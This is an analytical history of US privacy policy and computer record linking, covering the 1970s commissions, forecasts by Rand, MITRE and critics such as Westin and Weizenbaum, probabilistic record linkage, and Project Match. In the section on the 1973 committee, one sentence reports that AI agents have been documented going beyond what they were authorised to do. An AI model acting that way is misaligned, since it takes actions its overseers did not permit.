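The part about liberty does not necessarily follow. The Railroad Retirement Board's check on unemployment payments was a connection between two systems, and losing it wasted public money without any obvious gain in freedom. Whether a connection harms people depends on what the agency does after it finds a match. The commission's stronger point was that officials who judge each connection only on its own merits can approve every one and still create a combined system that they would have rejected if anyone had proposed it whole.

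### Would markets restrain companies better?

The commission declined to extend the Privacy Act to private companies, partly because it expected economic incentives to restrain them more easily than they would restrain government. Customers who understood a company's practices could take their business elsewhere. Companies also feared lawsuits, and an employee whose mistake cost the firm money could lose his job. Government offices faced much weaker pressures of both kinds.

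The Privacy Protection Study Commission gave reasons to doubt this in the opening chapter of the same report. It observed that competing firms tended to ask for the same information, that people poorly understood how the firms differed, and that customers often had little opportunity to choose. Many services, such as credit and insurance, had become necessities. The Commission also found that more and more of the records that shaped people's lives were kept by organisations with which they had no direct relationship. People could not respond by taking their business elsewhere, because they were not customers of these organisations.

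Perhaps for these reasons, the commission relied on markets less than its general argument suggests. It trusted voluntary action mainly for mailing lists and most employment records. Elsewhere it generally proposed legal duties, because it thought voluntary compliance would be too uneven. It recommended compulsory rules for insurance companies even though one of its seven members was the president of the insurer Aetna.

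Later events count against relying on markets alone. Relyea lists later privacy laws for cable television, video rental, telecommunications, children's online services and banking. Their passage suggests that legislators repeatedly found the existing incentives inadequate, though it does not measure how companies behaved. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed data on about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to deal with the company. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with regulators and states.

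However, the commission was comparing companies with government, and government has had its own failures. Relyea cites a 2000 survey by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The survey found that 23 of 70 agencies had passed personal information from their websites to third parties, mostly other agencies. The evidence here does not settle whether companies or government did worse, but it shows that customers' choices were a weaker protection than the commission's general argument implied.

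### What Congress enacted

The commission made 162 recommendations. Relyea (2004), in *Privacy Protection*, counts about 200 bills that incorporated them, but few of the larger proposals became law.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fair information practices for federal agencies (1973) | Enacted in 1974, with exemptions |
| One code for government and private organisations (1973) | Not enacted; Congress passed separate laws for particular industries |
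| A right to refuse to give a Social Security number unless federal law requires it (1973) | Enacted in part in 1974; agencies could keep demanding the number where an earlier law or regulation had required it |
| Notice to customers, and a chance to object, when government seeks their bank records (1977) | Enacted in part in 1978, for federal requests |
| Fair information practices for insurance and medical records (1977) | Bills failed at the end of the 1979–80 Congress |
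| Protection for records that agencies retrieve by attribute (1977) | Not enacted |
| Damages for intangible harm under the Privacy Act (1977) | Not enacted |
| A permanent, independent privacy body (1977) | Not enacted by 2004 |

The commission's success on bank records followed a Supreme Court case. Treasury agents who suspected Mitchell Miller, a Georgia businessman, of running an illegal distillery obtained his bank records without his knowledge. In April 1976 the court ruled that the records belonged to the bank and that Miller had no constitutional interest in them. The commission wanted Congress to create such an interest by statute, and the Right to Financial Privacy Act largely did so for requests from the federal government. The act took effect in March 1979, according to Trubow and Hudson's *The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978*.

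The commission deserves only part of the credit. The Cato Institute traces a first draft of the law to Representative Fortney Stark of California in 1973, two years before the commission began work.

President Jimmy Carter tried to revive the rest of the programme. His *National Privacy Policy Message to the Congress* (1979) announced "sweeping proposals", including a right for people to see the reports that banks, insurers and loan companies shared about them. The insurance and medical bills failed the following year, and Relyea reports that strong opposition discouraged further attempts for several years.

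Under the Privacy Act a person could recover only "actual damages", which the commission took to mean provable financial loss. The commission proposed compensation of between $1,000 and $10,000 for harms such as mental suffering or a damaged reputation, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. The *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* (2004) notes that the Supreme Court consulted the commission's mandate and recommendation when it interpreted the damages provision in *Doe v. Chao* (2004). The court treated Congress's inaction as evidence for a narrow reading, and decided that people had to prove some actual damages before they could collect even the act's $1,000 minimum.

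The 1973 committee expected individuals and courts to do most of the enforcing, but by 1977 the commission had concluded that enforcement by individuals was "simply ineffective on a broad scale", because lawsuits were expensive and a plaintiff had to show that the agency had acted wilfully. It therefore recommended an independent federal body to oversee agencies' compliance and advise on new laws. It also wanted every agency to put one official in charge of applying the act, which it considered the minimum necessary. In 2004 a bill to require a senior privacy official in every major department was still before a House committee.

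## Technical forecasts and the cost of merging files

With the Privacy Act weakly enforced, Americans still relied heavily on technical barriers to keep agencies from merging their files. How long those barriers would last depended partly on the price and power of computers. Forecasters at the Rand Corporation tried to predict these in 1964, as did an analyst at the research company MITRE in 1971 and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee in 1973. They often judged the machines well but were less good at predicting the effects of ten or twenty years of ordinary improvements.

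### What the 1973 committee expected

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee said the possibility of a master file with a dossier on nearly everybody was "currently remote". Merging unrelated files efficiently required much common technical structure and enough information to match individual records with certainty. The committee added that organisations guarded their own records, and it doubted that anyone could justify even the dollar cost of a national dossier bank.

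The committee did not say how long the possibility would stay remote. It pointed out that designers could avoid both technical obstacles by planning for merging from the start. A few systems shared between jurisdictions already worked this way, and the committee thought the practice might be spreading.

The committee also made the broader prediction, much as Westin and Baker had, that economic and organisational limits on computers would not change radically "during the next few years" and that "no dramatic breakthroughs" were in sight. It acknowledged that computing power and storage were steadily getting cheaper. New minicomputers already matched the big systems of five years earlier at a much lower price.

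This forecast was reasonable for a few years but a poor guide to the following decade, because steady improvement can greatly change what is affordable without any breakthrough. O'Neill (1971), in *A Technology Assessment Methodology*, cited a rough measure of computing power: the size of a machine's memory divided by the time it takes to do an addition. This measure had been growing tenfold every two or three years. Even at tenfold every three years, it would grow 10,000-fold in twelve years. O'Neill warned that such growth could not continue indefinitely, but even a much smaller increase would have changed which files an agency could afford to merge.

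The committee also expected trained specialists to remain the only users of computers. That was true in most government offices in the mid-1970s, but companies began selling ready-built personal computers in 1977.

The committee found "no evidence" that anyone could build a computer capable of "taking over" something it had not been specifically programmed to take over. That was a fair description of the evidence in 1973, but computers are no longer limited in this way. AI agents in 2026 plan and carry out long software tasks whose steps nobody wrote in advance, and developers have documented agents going beyond what they were authorised to do. The committee was still right to direct readers' attention to record-keepers, who caused the problems it was asked to study.

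### Rand's expert panels

Rand's forecasts are easier to test because most have dates. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi technique, which replaces a meeting of experts with a series of questionnaires. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and some of the reasons for them. Without a meeting, a forceful speaker cannot sway the experts, and nobody has to defend a position they have taken in public.

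Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were Rand staff or consultants. The experts sat on six panels, which each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For many events, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought the event had an even chance of happening, and published the median. They gave exact medians for only some events but listed the events in order of date, so the neighbouring entries show roughly when the experts expected the others.

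| Event | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A central data store with wide access for finding information | Between 1975 and 1983 | Lawyers could search case law on the Lexis service from 1973; the general public had to wait for the web in the 1990s |
| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25 per cent of the workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 | No displacement on this scale is visible in US unemployment, which was about 6 per cent in 1979 |
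| Direct links from shops to banks to check credit and record sales | Between 1974 and 1979 | Electronic card authorisation began in 1973; shop terminals became common in the 1980s |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by management in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Partly true of industry, where computers reordered stock and scored credit applications; governments did not hand over national planning |
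| A machine that scores above 150 on printed IQ tests | 1990 | Did not happen by 1990 or by 2000 |

These verdicts depend heavily on how one reads the questions. A worker displaced by a computer may find another job, so low unemployment does not strictly refute the forecast about offices. "Wide access" could mean access for lawyers or for everyone. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and regretted asking for a specific date for developments that were bound to be gradual.

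Rand's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), is more generous. Bauman finds that many of the predictions came true, and gives automated language translators as an example. But the science panel expected these between 1971 and 1975, and translators good enough for everyday use took decades longer. Bauman counts predictions that had come true by 2020, a much easier test than whether they came true on time. She does note one large error in the other direction, which is that the population panel expected eight billion people by 2100, but the world had 7.8 billion in 2020.

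Half of the experts expected automatic decision-making later than the median date, and the middle half of their dates ran from 1977 to 1997. When Gordon and Helmer asked for the year by which an event was 90 per cent likely, the answer was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance date. If that ratio held for automatic decision-making, the experts would have been 90 per cent confident of it only by about 1991.

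Repeated questioning brought the experts closer together. Across the panels, the range covering the middle half of their dates shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. The experts became more confident, but their forecast for a machine that could pass IQ tests got worse in the last round, when that range narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000 and the median moved from 1995 to 1990.

One panellist objected that publishing a forecast could change the result. Gordon and Helmer replied that a forecaster could in principle allow for this. Suppose announcing a probability *x* changes the true probability to *f(x)*. If the forecast is self-defeating, *f(x)* falls as *x* rises, and if it falls without sudden jumps, exactly one announced probability will equal the true one. In an invented example where *f(x)* = 0.8 − 0.6*x*, announcing 80 per cent would make the true chance 32 per cent, but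 announcing 50 per cent would make it 50 per cent. Their argument proves that a consistent forecast exists, but finding it requires knowing how people will react. The critics of the National Data Center could not have known how strongly Congress would respond to their warnings.

### MITRE's forecast for 1980–85

O'Neill's assessment was one of a set of studies that MITRE did while developing methods for the White House science office. It took only six months of one person's work, and O'Neill told readers to treat its numbers as rough indications of direction. O'Neill forecast computer speeds rather well. The fast computers of 1970 performed about three to ten million operations a second, and O'Neill expected between 100 million and a billion or more by 1980–85. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 could reach nearly two billion calculations a second.

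He also expected small, cheap computers to match the medium and large ones of the late 1960s, and networks of connected data banks to become the main way of organising information. Networks were a better forecast than a single master file, because an agency that can query another agency's computer has little need to copy everything into one place. The committee also observed that people could experience some effects of a national data bank without anyone building one.

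O'Neill quoted a 1968 estimate by the computer scientist Ruth Davis that about 200 of the 40,000 computers in the United States were linked to communication lines. Davis expected the total number of computers to almost double during the 1970s and half of them to be linked, which would mean about 200 times as many linked computers.

Based on these trends, O'Neill warned that without adequate safeguards, people should expect "a serious level of abuse of the rights of citizens". He therefore did not assume that the cost of the technology would continue to protect them.

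### When the barriers gave way

The committee's own example, the health system on the Indian reservation, held about 3,500 characters on each patient. A national dossier with records of that length on 210 million Americans would have needed 735 billion characters of storage. According to O'Neill, most large storage devices in 1970 held between several hundred million and several billion characters, but a few held trillions. The largest could therefore already have stored a file of that size on every American.

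Price was a more serious obstacle than capacity. In 1980 the manufacturer Morrow Designs sold a 26-megabyte disk drive for about $5,000. Enough of them to hold the whole file would have cost about $140 million. A determined national government could have paid that, and it could have spent far less by keeping the file on tape, so storage cost had probably stopped being a firm barrier for a large government by about 1980. By 2009 a single drive that could hold everything cost less than $100.

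Processing time fell in a similar way. Comparing every person in one file of a million with every person in another file of the same size means checking a trillion pairs. If each comparison takes 100 operations, a computer performing ten million operations a second needs about 116 days, and one performing a billion needs about 28 hours. Programmers could shorten the job without a faster computer by sorting both files by year of birth and comparing only people born in the same year. If 70 birth years were equally common, the older computer would finish in under two days, but it would miss anyone whose year of birth was wrong in one file.

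Incompatibility between files became less of a problem more slowly, and there is no price series for it. In 1986 the American National Standards Institute adopted SQL, a common language for querying databases, which made it easier for programmers to work with systems from different suppliers. But two agencies that use SQL can still define "income" or "household" differently, so somebody has to compare the definitions and decide whether the records can sensibly be joined. The spread of computer matching by the mid-1980s suggests that agencies could do this once and then reuse the work.

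The loss of these barriers also had benefits. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee noted that the programming costs that kept detectives from fishing through a credit bureau's files could also keep citizens and journalists from examining public records. Cheaper searches could therefore help people hold an agency to account, as well as help the agency watch them.

### How to match records without a shared number

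The committee listed uncertain matching as its last technical barrier, but it set the standard too high by asking for certainty. In 1959 the geneticist Howard Newcombe and colleagues had described using a computer to link marriage and birth records in British Columbia by probability. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, gave the method a formal basis in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), four years before the committee reported.

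Their method compares two records field by field and uses two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people.

Each field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. The score is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The computer accepts pairs with high scores and rejects pairs with low ones, and a clerk examines those in between, as clerks at the National Driver Register did.

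Suppose surnames agree in 95 per cent of true pairs and one in 1,000 false pairs. The other 5 per cent of true pairs disagree because people sometimes change their names when they marry or clerks make mistakes. Agreement on the surname then adds log₂(0.95/0.001), or about 9.9 bits. If birth dates agree in 97 per cent of true pairs and one in 20,000 false pairs, agreement on the birth date adds about 14.2 bits, for a total of about 24.1 bits.

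Suppose the person appears exactly once in a file of a million people. Before anyone compares the fields, the odds that a randomly chosen record is the right one are about one to a million. Raising those odds to even takes about 19.9 bits. The remaining 4.2 bits from the surname and birth date raise them to about 18 to 1, so a record that matches on both is about 95 per cent likely to be the right one.

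The odds depend on what the agency already knows. If there is only a one in ten chance that the person is in the file, the odds fall to about 1.8 to 1. They fall about as far for somebody called Smith, because roughly one American in a hundred has that surname. A careful system therefore gives less weight to a match on a common name than to a match on a rare one.

Adding the scores also assumes that, among true pairs and separately among false pairs, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. Twins break this rule because they share a birth date and usually a surname. In the million-person file, about 0.05 unrelated people would match a given person on both fields by chance. About 2 per cent of Americans were twins, so twins could add as many as 0.02 false matches, which would reduce the odds from 18 to 1 to about 13 to 1. First names cause a milder problem because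 they go in and out of fashion, so they partly repeat the information about age already in the birth date.

### What withholding a universal identifier can do

In a national file of 200 million people, a surname and birth date are no longer enough to identify someone. About ten other people would match on both, so any one match would probably be wrong. But most agencies hold other details too. Suppose first names agree in 90 per cent of true pairs and 1 per cent of false ones, and states of birth agree in 96 per cent of true pairs and 4 per cent of false ones. If both also agree, the odds that the pair is a true match rise to about 200 to 1.

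Together, these four details supply about 35 bits of information if they are independent. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so it supplies at most about 30 bits. Withholding a universal identifier therefore cannot prevent linkage between files that contain reliable names, birth dates and birthplaces. It works better where those details are missing or unreliable. On the Indian reservation, patients used several different names, and the system's managers were developing their own numbers and a cross-referenced list of each patient's aliases.

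A shared number still helps, because it does not change when someone marries and a computer can match it exactly without estimating probabilities. Refusing to create one makes joining files more expensive and may delay some projects. Agencies that join files without one will miss more true matches and accept more false ones.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee wanted to restrict use of the Social Security number to discourage linkage until strong safeguards existed. It believed those safeguards would leave little danger of inappropriate linkage, and it did not claim that the restriction would make linkage impossible. This approach was sensible, but it gave Congress only a limited time to act. Fellegi and Sunter had already published a method for linking records without a shared number, and the computing power needed to apply it to whole populations was getting cheaper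 every year.

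## Forecasts by computing critics

Engineers could estimate when agencies would be able to join their files cheaply, but had less to say about whether agencies would want to or who would be accountable for the results. Five academics made forecasts about those questions between 1967 and 1976: the law professor Arthur Miller, Alan Westin (in a magazine piece written before his site visits), the sociologist James Rule, and the computer scientists Joseph Weizenbaum and Abbe Mowshowitz. They usually predicted the direction of change better than its timing, and most focused more on governments than on companies.

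### Miller on dossiers and cheap access

In his Atlantic cover story *The National Data Center and Personal Privacy*, Miller (1967) predicted that television, satellites and lasers would link computers "in the foreseeable future", so distance would no longer limit who could read a file. He also saw benefits, such as a planned medical data bank that doctors could consult from thousands of miles away.

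Miller worried about the same easy access when the files were about people. Ius Mentis' *Pamflet tegen de bewaarplicht, uit 1967(!)* (2008) reproduces the central passage, in which he described a computer that always wanted more information and never forgot any. He thought the technology was moving so fast that the line between statistical and intelligence systems was "bound to be obliterated", so even a harmless statistical centre could be a "foot in the door" for federal surveillance of individuals.

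Nobody can test the prediction about the centre, because it never opened. The broader claim about the line between the two kinds of system is only half right. Computers did remove much of the technical difficulty of using statistical records against individuals, but lawmakers both weakened and strengthened the legal protections, so "bound to" was too strong. In 2001 the Patriot Act let the Attorney General seek a court order for federal education survey records in terrorism cases. A year later Congress made it a crime for officials to wilfully disclose information that people had given in confidence for statistics.

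The easiest of Miller's forecasts to check is in his book *The Assault on Privacy* (1971), quoted by the history website Bunk. He expected that people would soon get most of their knowledge from "electronic information nodes" in homes, schools and offices, connected to local, national and international data networks. He described the internet very well but expected it too early. Mowshowitz reports in *Computers and Society in the Past Half Century* (2024) that nearly 55 per cent of American homes had internet service by 2003 and 95 per cent by 2024. If "soon" meant within ten years, Miller's forecast was about two decades early.

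The security writer Bruce Schneier was more generous, calling the Atlantic piece "eerily prescient" about both computers and the ways government would abuse them (*1967 Article on Data Privacy and Security*, 2008). That is fair on computers, but Miller identified the danger of abuse without saying how often or when it would occur, so almost any later scandal could count in Miller's favour.

Miller (1969) also thought computers might need broad regulation. *Personal Privacy in the Computer Age* compared the pressures building around them with those that had led to the regulation of railroads, airlines and broadcasting. The pressure was real, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law (Ozer, 2025).

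### Westin's scenario for 1975

Westin's 1968 article in Playboy is the easiest of these forecasts to check, because he set it in 1975, only seven years ahead. Gizmodo's *In Dystopian 1975, The Government's "Snooping Machine" Watches Us All* reproduces long extracts. In Westin's scenario, an ordinary citizen named Roger M. Smith is driving to work on a turnpike. At the tollgate, a television camera scans his licence plate and a computer checks the number against lists of wanted persons, stolen cars and traffic offenders. If it finds a match, police 100 yards down the road know before he reaches them.

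Smith then puts his thumb in front of a scanner and recites his name and national identity number into a microphone. He does this all day, because thumbprint, voice and number have replaced money for everything except small change. Each payment leaves a permanent record. Four master files cover every American. Three hold education, employment and financial records, and the fourth, a "national citizenship file", combines federal, state and local records.

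Westin expected convenience to produce the trail of records. He called the trail a "byproduct of the cashless society", since a payment system without cash has to identify the payer. This was a good insight, because card and phone payments do leave such a trail.

The dates were badly wrong. *The Road Watches You* (Garfinkel, 1995) reports that by 1995 drivers could cross New York's Tappan Zee Bridge without stopping, while a computer read a tag inside the windshield and charged their account. This produced the record of movements Westin had imagined, but twenty years late and without using a thumbprint or voice. Plate scanning took longer. *Your car, tracked* (Farivar, 2012) describes Tiburon, a small California town whose council voted in November 2009 to put plate readers on the only two roads in and out, making it one of the first American towns to do so. The readers can scan 60 plates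 a second and compare them with a "hot list" of wanted and stolen vehicles, which is very close to what Westin imagined for 1975.

Cash has still not disappeared, and Westin's claim about storage was also premature. He wrote that a new laser memory could fit 20 double-spaced pages about every American on one reel of tape. At 1,500 characters a page and 200 million people, that is six trillion characters. Standard tape cartridges reached this capacity in 2015, although each holds much less tape than Westin's reel.

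Westin was wrong partly because he assumed the whole country would soon install what a laboratory could demonstrate. Putting a camera at one tollgate is an engineering problem, but replacing cash requires nearly every shop, bank and employer to change its equipment. His forecast also depended on several things happening together. If a cashless economy, a national identity number and merged government files had each independently had an even chance of arriving by 1975, the chance of all three would have been one in eight.

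It would be unfair to treat Westin's scenario in a men's magazine as his considered estimate, and his visits to 55 organisations soon gave him a much more cautious view. But the scenario shows why a vivid forecast can be useful and still be a poor guide to timing. A legislator who took it literally would have concluded in 1975 that the danger had passed, when most of the devices were still to come.

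### Rule on what organisations want

James Rule put much less weight on machines. For *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973), he studied British police, driver-licensing and National Insurance records, and American credit reporting and charge cards. According to Kling and Allen's summary in *How the Marriage of Management and Computing Intensifies the Struggle* (1993), Rule argued that organisations have rules to enforce on the people they deal with, and collect information to make those people's behaviour more predictable and acceptable. For example, a lender wants to know who will repay, and a licensing office wants to know who has been banned from driving.

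A small-town shopkeeper knew his customers from church and his children's school, but an organisation with a million clients has to rely on records. On this account, organisations' demand for information comes before the computer, and cheaper computers let them meet more of it. That explains why agencies might expand their files without any plot, and why a legal right to correct one's record would do little to slow that expansion.

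Rule's mechanism implies that organisations will collect the most information about people whose conduct they need to control, such as borrowers, drivers and benefit claimants, and much less about people who merely buy things. People can check this comparison even though the mechanism has no date attached.

This held up well for government and credit, but poorly for the rest of commerce. Kling and Allen's main counterexample is Marketplace:Household, a database on compact disc that the software company Lotus announced in the early 1990s. It would have given anyone with a fairly cheap Apple computer personal data on more than 120 million Americans. Lotus had no rules to enforce on those people. It wanted to sell information about them. (It withdrew the product in 1991 after more than 30,000 complaints.)

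Kling and Allen attributed such products to managers trained in data analysis, who look for profitable ways to use whatever records they can get. They expected this style of business to expand over the next 20 years. By 2013, companies that made their money from targeted advertising were among the largest in the world, so this forecast did better than the one Rule's theory implies. The two explanations are compatible, though, since a bank can use the same file to decide whom to trust and what to sell them.

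In *Privacy in Peril?*, Rule (2007) described how the process might continue without anyone choosing the result. His example was a school in Edenthorpe, England, that was experimenting with radio tags in pupils' clothing. Defenders of the tags could say that they changed nothing, because teachers had always been expected to know where pupils were. Rule replied that "more relentless accomplishment of long-standing aims" eventually produces a different kind of world, in which institutions can reach into every personal moment. He admitted that it was hard to say which step went too far. The process is not automatic, since parents in Sutter, California, stopped a similar scheme in 2004.

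Rule still focuses on organisations. *Taking Privacy Seriously* (Rule, 2024) has a chapter called "Don't blame technology". But his remedies now go well beyond enforcement. His eleven proposed reforms include a right to withdraw from any personal data system that the law does not require, and a property right that would stop companies from profiting from people's data without permission. The property right is aimed at the kind of business that he explained least well in 1973.

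### Weizenbaum on programs nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation. He is best known as a critic for his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), but he had already set out much of its argument in a 1972 article in *Science*, "On the Impact of the Computer on Society". He began by agreeing with the sceptics that computers had affected society far less than the press suggested. He pointed out that airline reservation systems and computerised hospitals served mostly the affluent. He thought the important effects would be indirect and had not yet arrived.

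He argued that teams of programmers build a very large system over many years, adding techniques until it works. By the time an organisation relies on it, most of the programmers have left, and no person or small group understands the whole. Decisions then follow rules that nobody can state. Officials also cannot safely revise those rules, because any substantial change may break the system. Since nobody wrote the rules as a whole, nobody feels responsible for the results, and a person who objects has no theory or author to challenge.

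Weizenbaum contrasted the military target-selection systems he criticised with Dendral, a chemistry program based on explicit theory. A chemist who disagreed with Dendral's answer could dispute the theory behind it. His objection was therefore to systems without a stated basis, and it would largely not apply to a simple program with published rules.

The claim that such systems become impossible to change is too strong. Before 2000, governments and companies had to repair huge numbers of old programs that stored years as two digits. Mowshowitz says society "dodged a bullet", which it did because programmers altered systems that many of the original developers had long since left. The work was slow and expensive, which fits a weaker version of Weizenbaum's claim. Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes his 1976 book, in which he wrote that a thoroughly integrated computer cannot be removed without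 fatally damaging the structure around it. He conceded that this was "virtually a tautology", and it is no use as a forecast because a tautology cannot turn out to be false.

His warning about responsibility has aged better. Mowshowitz thinks courts ignored it when they adopted algorithms for bail and sentencing hearings, and official inquiries into benefit scandals later had to work out who was responsible for a computer's decisions.

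Weizenbaum's most precise forecast concerned speech recognition. In 1972 he asked whether people would not use it "primarily to spy on private communications". Weizenbaum (1976) restated the point more carefully in *A Response to John McCarthy*, part of a dispute with McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research. He said that if such systems were built, large organisations such as the government would use them for snooping. As evidence he cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States, and using computers to sort them. He inferred that only a technical limit kept the agency from doing the same with telephone calls.

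That inference was right. The Intercept (2015) reported that documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden showed widespread use of automated speech recognition at the NSA. Benton Institute's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text* explains that this mattered because the agency could monitor only a tiny percentage of calls when a person had to listen to each one. The documents do not make clear how extensively the NSA used speech recognition on conversations that included people in the United States.

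The 1972 version was wrong to say "primarily", since most people now encounter speech recognition through dictation, captions and voice assistants. Weizenbaum also misjudged cost. According to *And finally …*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, he thought a speech system might be too expensive even for a large hospital. He also asked whether anyone except governments and very large corporations would be able to use computer networks. By 2022, 97 per cent of Americans were using smartphones, according to Mowshowitz. Weizenbaum's predictions about what a powerful agency would do with the technology were much more accurate than those about who else would get it.

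McCarthy read Weizenbaum as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum denied saying this, and quoted his own statement that he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle reach. He thought some tasks should be left to people however capable computers became. Their real disagreement was over psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist that cured its patients, whereas Weizenbaum thought patients would come to see themselves as objects, and that a cure did not justify this.

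Better machines cannot settle that argument, because Weizenbaum had already granted that they might be very good. He still has to say which tasks are off limits and why. Sarasin (2022) reread the book and found it sweeping, backward-looking and contradictory. Weizenbaum's broad claims about human dignity are open to that criticism, but his narrower argument about large systems and responsibility does not depend on those claims.

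### Mowshowitz marks his own book

In *The Conquest of Will* (1976), Abbe Mowshowitz argued that computers lend themselves to central control even when an organisation spreads its work over many offices. If head office writes its policy into the software that every branch uses, branch staff can appear to decide each case while head office has already fixed most of the results. He also rejected the common defence that a complex society needs direction from the top, comparing that argument to the divine right of kings.

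He expected "computer utilities", which would supply computing to homes much as other utilities supply electricity. In 2024 he reprinted the book with a review of how it had aged.

| What Mowshowitz wrote in 1976 | His verdict in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The computer utility would bring the computer into the home, with shopping, entertainment and education | The internet now offers most of these services |
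| It would eliminate cash | Cash survives; web purchases were nearly 15 per cent of US retail sales in 2022 |
| It would turn government into "an omniscient and ubiquitous force" | This has yet to happen, and neither has inescapable visual surveillance |
| Its main social effect would be to concentrate information in the hands of bureaucrats and officials | This happened, but business managers gained the information too |
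| Information systems might make their most distinctive contribution to government by bringing in citizens' wishes | Governments built websites, and direct participation in decisions "quietly faded away" |

Mowshowitz's forecast of omniscient government had no date, but he tied it to the arrival of a universal computer network, and most American homes were online by 2003. By his own account, the network arrived without leading to omniscient government, at least over the next two decades. His assessment describes the position in early 2024, before the federal government's data consolidation of 2025, and may already be out of date.

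Many observers in the mid-1970s expected computers to revive something like the town meeting. Mowshowitz says that officials "had other ideas". They adopted the technology for publishing information but left out the part that would have given citizens a share in decisions. His own theory would have predicted this, because he had seen that powerful people shape how organisations use computers, but he was slow to apply the point to citizen participation, a use he liked.

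His strongest self-criticism is that the critics of the 1970s focused too much on government and not enough on the private sector, because there was no online commerce to produce huge files on what consumers did. He now thinks manipulation by business is at least as worrying as manipulation by government. He also says people in the mid-1970s knew about networks but poorly understood the consequences of using them widely. Discussion of privacy focused on records inside large organisations, and fair information practices gave people rights over those records. These practices offer much less protection when people publish details about themselves on social media, or when someone can identify a person by combining several sources that contain no name or number.

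Part of his explanation is that technology spread faster than before. The telephone took 113 years to reach 95 per cent of American homes, while the internet took 32 years to reach the same share after it opened to commerce in 1992. Faster adoption better explains why forecasts got the timing of a change wrong than why they got its direction wrong. The critics' main mistake about companies was to assume that the organisations with the most computers in 1975 would remain the ones to worry about.

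Some of his evidence is weak. To show that computers centralised control in large organisations, he cites the pay of top chief executives, which rose about 1,209 per cent between 1978 and 2022, while a typical worker's rose 15 per cent. Although executives gained financially, that doesn't establish who made the decisions, and he admits elsewhere that inequality grew for complex reasons. He also says that privacy "has all but disappeared", which is hard to reconcile with his finding that inescapable surveillance has not happened. He may mean that companies and governments together know a great deal about everyone, although no single body knows everything. This differs from what he predicted, and laws aimed at one central authority would not prevent it.

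### Were the fears exaggerated?

People who thought so had good evidence. Westin and Baker had found few of the new dossiers on their visits. Westin's tollgate, cashless economy and citizenship file had not appeared by the end of 1975. Weizenbaum was not trying to reassure anyone, but he agreed in 1972 that the press had overstated the computer's effects. Mowshowitz, who had forecast an omniscient government, reported nearly fifty years later that none existed. Public opposition had also succeeded against the National Data Center, the Lotus database and the tags in Sutter.

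This evidence counts strongly against anyone who claimed that total surveillance was close or inevitable, but much less against Rule, who expected surveillance to grow gradually as organisations extended their ordinary purposes. The successful protests support both sides, because they show that the feared outcome was avoidable, but also that somebody had to be alarmed enough to prevent it.

The sceptics' case also depends on whether rules or costs had held organisations back, which the 1972 study could not show. Weizenbaum's speech-recognition forecast is an unusually good test of this, because he could point to an agency that was already intercepting other kinds of message before it could transcribe calls automatically. The agency began automatic transcription once the technology allowed it, so its earlier restraint had come from technical limits. This finding cannot be generalised to every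 welfare office or licensing bureau, most of which had less interest in secret information and more rules to follow.

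## Official counts of record linking in the United States, 1977 to 2026

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare called a national dossier file "currently remote". In 1977 the department compared the welfare rolls with the federal payroll, which was the first large federal test of whether rules or costs had kept ordinary offices from linking their files. By about 1985, such comparisons had become an ordinary way to run benefit programmes.

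### Project Match

Joseph Califano, the department's Secretary, wanted to find federal employees who were wrongly receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor families. A few states had been checking AFDC claims against wage records since the early 1970s, but the Office of Technology Assessment counts Project Match as the first major federal computer match.

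In the memo *Project Match* (1977), Jacobson, the Civil Service Commission's executive director, explained the procedure to federal personnel officers. A sample printout shows two lines with the same Social Security number. One, from the federal payroll, gives an invented employee's name, date of birth and salary. The other, from Maryland's welfare roll, gives his address and case number. Below them are spaces for his earnings in each of the previous three years. The employing agency supplied the missing facts, and the local welfare office then decided whether the person had been entitled to benefits. Jacobson warned that many employees would be entitled, since a federal job did not in itself disqualify anyone.

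A pilot covered the department's own 6,000 employees in Washington. According to Time, it produced 216 matches, including 77 people who were ineligible for welfare and 39 who were getting too much. More than half of the matches therefore involved an overpayment, which made a national search look worthwhile.

The national results were less impressive. Clarke (1995), in *Computer Matching by Government Agencies*, reports that the computer found 33,000 matches among about three million federal employees, which officials narrowed to 7,100. They investigated 638 cases and prosecuted 55. Courts convicted about 35 people, roughly one for every 940 matches, all of minor offences. None went to prison, and the fines totalled less than $10,000.

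Convictions are a poor measure of success because a welfare office saves money whenever it stops a mistaken payment, whether or not anyone broke the law. By the start of 1979, states reviewing 18,000 of the matches had found nearly 2,000 overpayments and nearly 1,900 ineligible people. Project officials put total savings at $17.9 million, much of it an estimate of future payments they expected to avoid.

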